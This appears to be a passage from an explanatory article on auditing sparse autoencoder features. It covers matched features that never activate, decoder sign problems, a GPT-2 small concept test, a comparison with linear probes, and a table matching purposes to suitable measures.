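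1. **Ablation.** Bal presented the true feature alone, set the matched learned feature's activation to zero, and measured how much the network's output for the true feature fell.
2. **Steering.** Bal presented inputs without the true feature, forced the matched feature to be active, and measured how much the output for the true feature rose.

Bal divided each change by the average change in the outputs for the other features. The median ratio for ablation was about 169 in the good SAE and exactly zero in the degraded one.

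The degraded SAE's median was zero because 17 of its 22 matched features did not activate on any of 500 inputs that contained the true feature. Their activations were already zero, so ablating them could not have any effect. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 matched features failed to activate in this way.

Most of the 17 features were probably poor matches, so it isn't surprising that they didn't respond. Bal describes them in the abstract as 77% of the features that pass a standard test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But SAEs with 13 active features recovered only about 11% of the 22 features by that standard, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed.

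Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter controls on randomness. In the degraded SAE, 18 matches passed the test, and 3 of them never activated. In the good SAE, all 22 matches passed, and 2 never activated. These rates are lower than before, but they are better evidence that a feature can match a concept nearly perfectly in its weights and still not detect it.

The silent matches in the good SAE came from pairs of true features with opposite directions. In one pair, the network represented feature 8 in almost exactly the opposite direction to feature 1, and Bal matched both to the same decoder column. The learned feature for that column activated every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was. Yet forcing its activation to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

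This column would seem unused if we counted activations only on inputs with feature 8, although its weights held a direction that could change the output. It would not seem dead in a count over all inputs, because it activates for feature 1. The SAE could not have used the column for feature 8, because that would take a negative activation and the SAE's activations are never negative. If the SAE reconstructs feature 8, it must use other columns. Bal doesn't report whether any of them pointed the right way and activated on inputs with feature 8, so ignoring the sign may have created some of the silent matches.

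The audit is a warning about weights at least as much as about activations. The decoder columns suggested that the SAE had found the features, but checking whether they activated showed that some matches didn't work. That check couldn't show that the silent features would still be useful for steering.

Bal also tested a public SAE on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and astronomy, each with 8 prompts that contained the concept and 8 that didn't. The true directions are unknown in a real model, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the average activation vectors for the two sets of prompts. Only 7 concepts had a matching column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and 1 of the 7 matches never activated.

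This sample is too small to give a useful rate, since the 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 7 runs from about 0.4% to 58%. Eight prompts are also too few to show that a feature is silent. A feature that activates on 31% of a concept's occurrences has a 5% chance of not activating on any of the eight.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

The audit suggests testing a feature for its intended use. For monitoring, the feature has to activate when the concept is present. For steering, its decoder vector has to change the output, whether or not the feature normally activates. Bal recommends repeating the tests whenever researchers retrain the SAE, because a feature's behavior may not carry over.

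An SAE may also be the wrong tool for monitoring a known concept. Smith and colleagues compared how well SAE features and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activation vectors) detect harmful requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of requests and on attempts to get around the model's safeguards. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests.

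| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sizing a dictionary | Number of live features, with their firing frequencies | Whether the sample is large and varied enough, and whether extra features improve reconstruction or only split existing ones |
| Comparing networks | $F$, from activation shares corrected for decoder norms | Same text, comparable scaling and SAE settings, several dictionary sizes, and results with and without dense features |
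| Monitoring a concept | How often the feature activates on labelled examples with and without the concept | Absorption, the effect of ablation, and whether a linear probe does better |
| Steering a model | Change in the output when researchers add the decoder vector | The vector's sign and scale, and side effects on other outputs |
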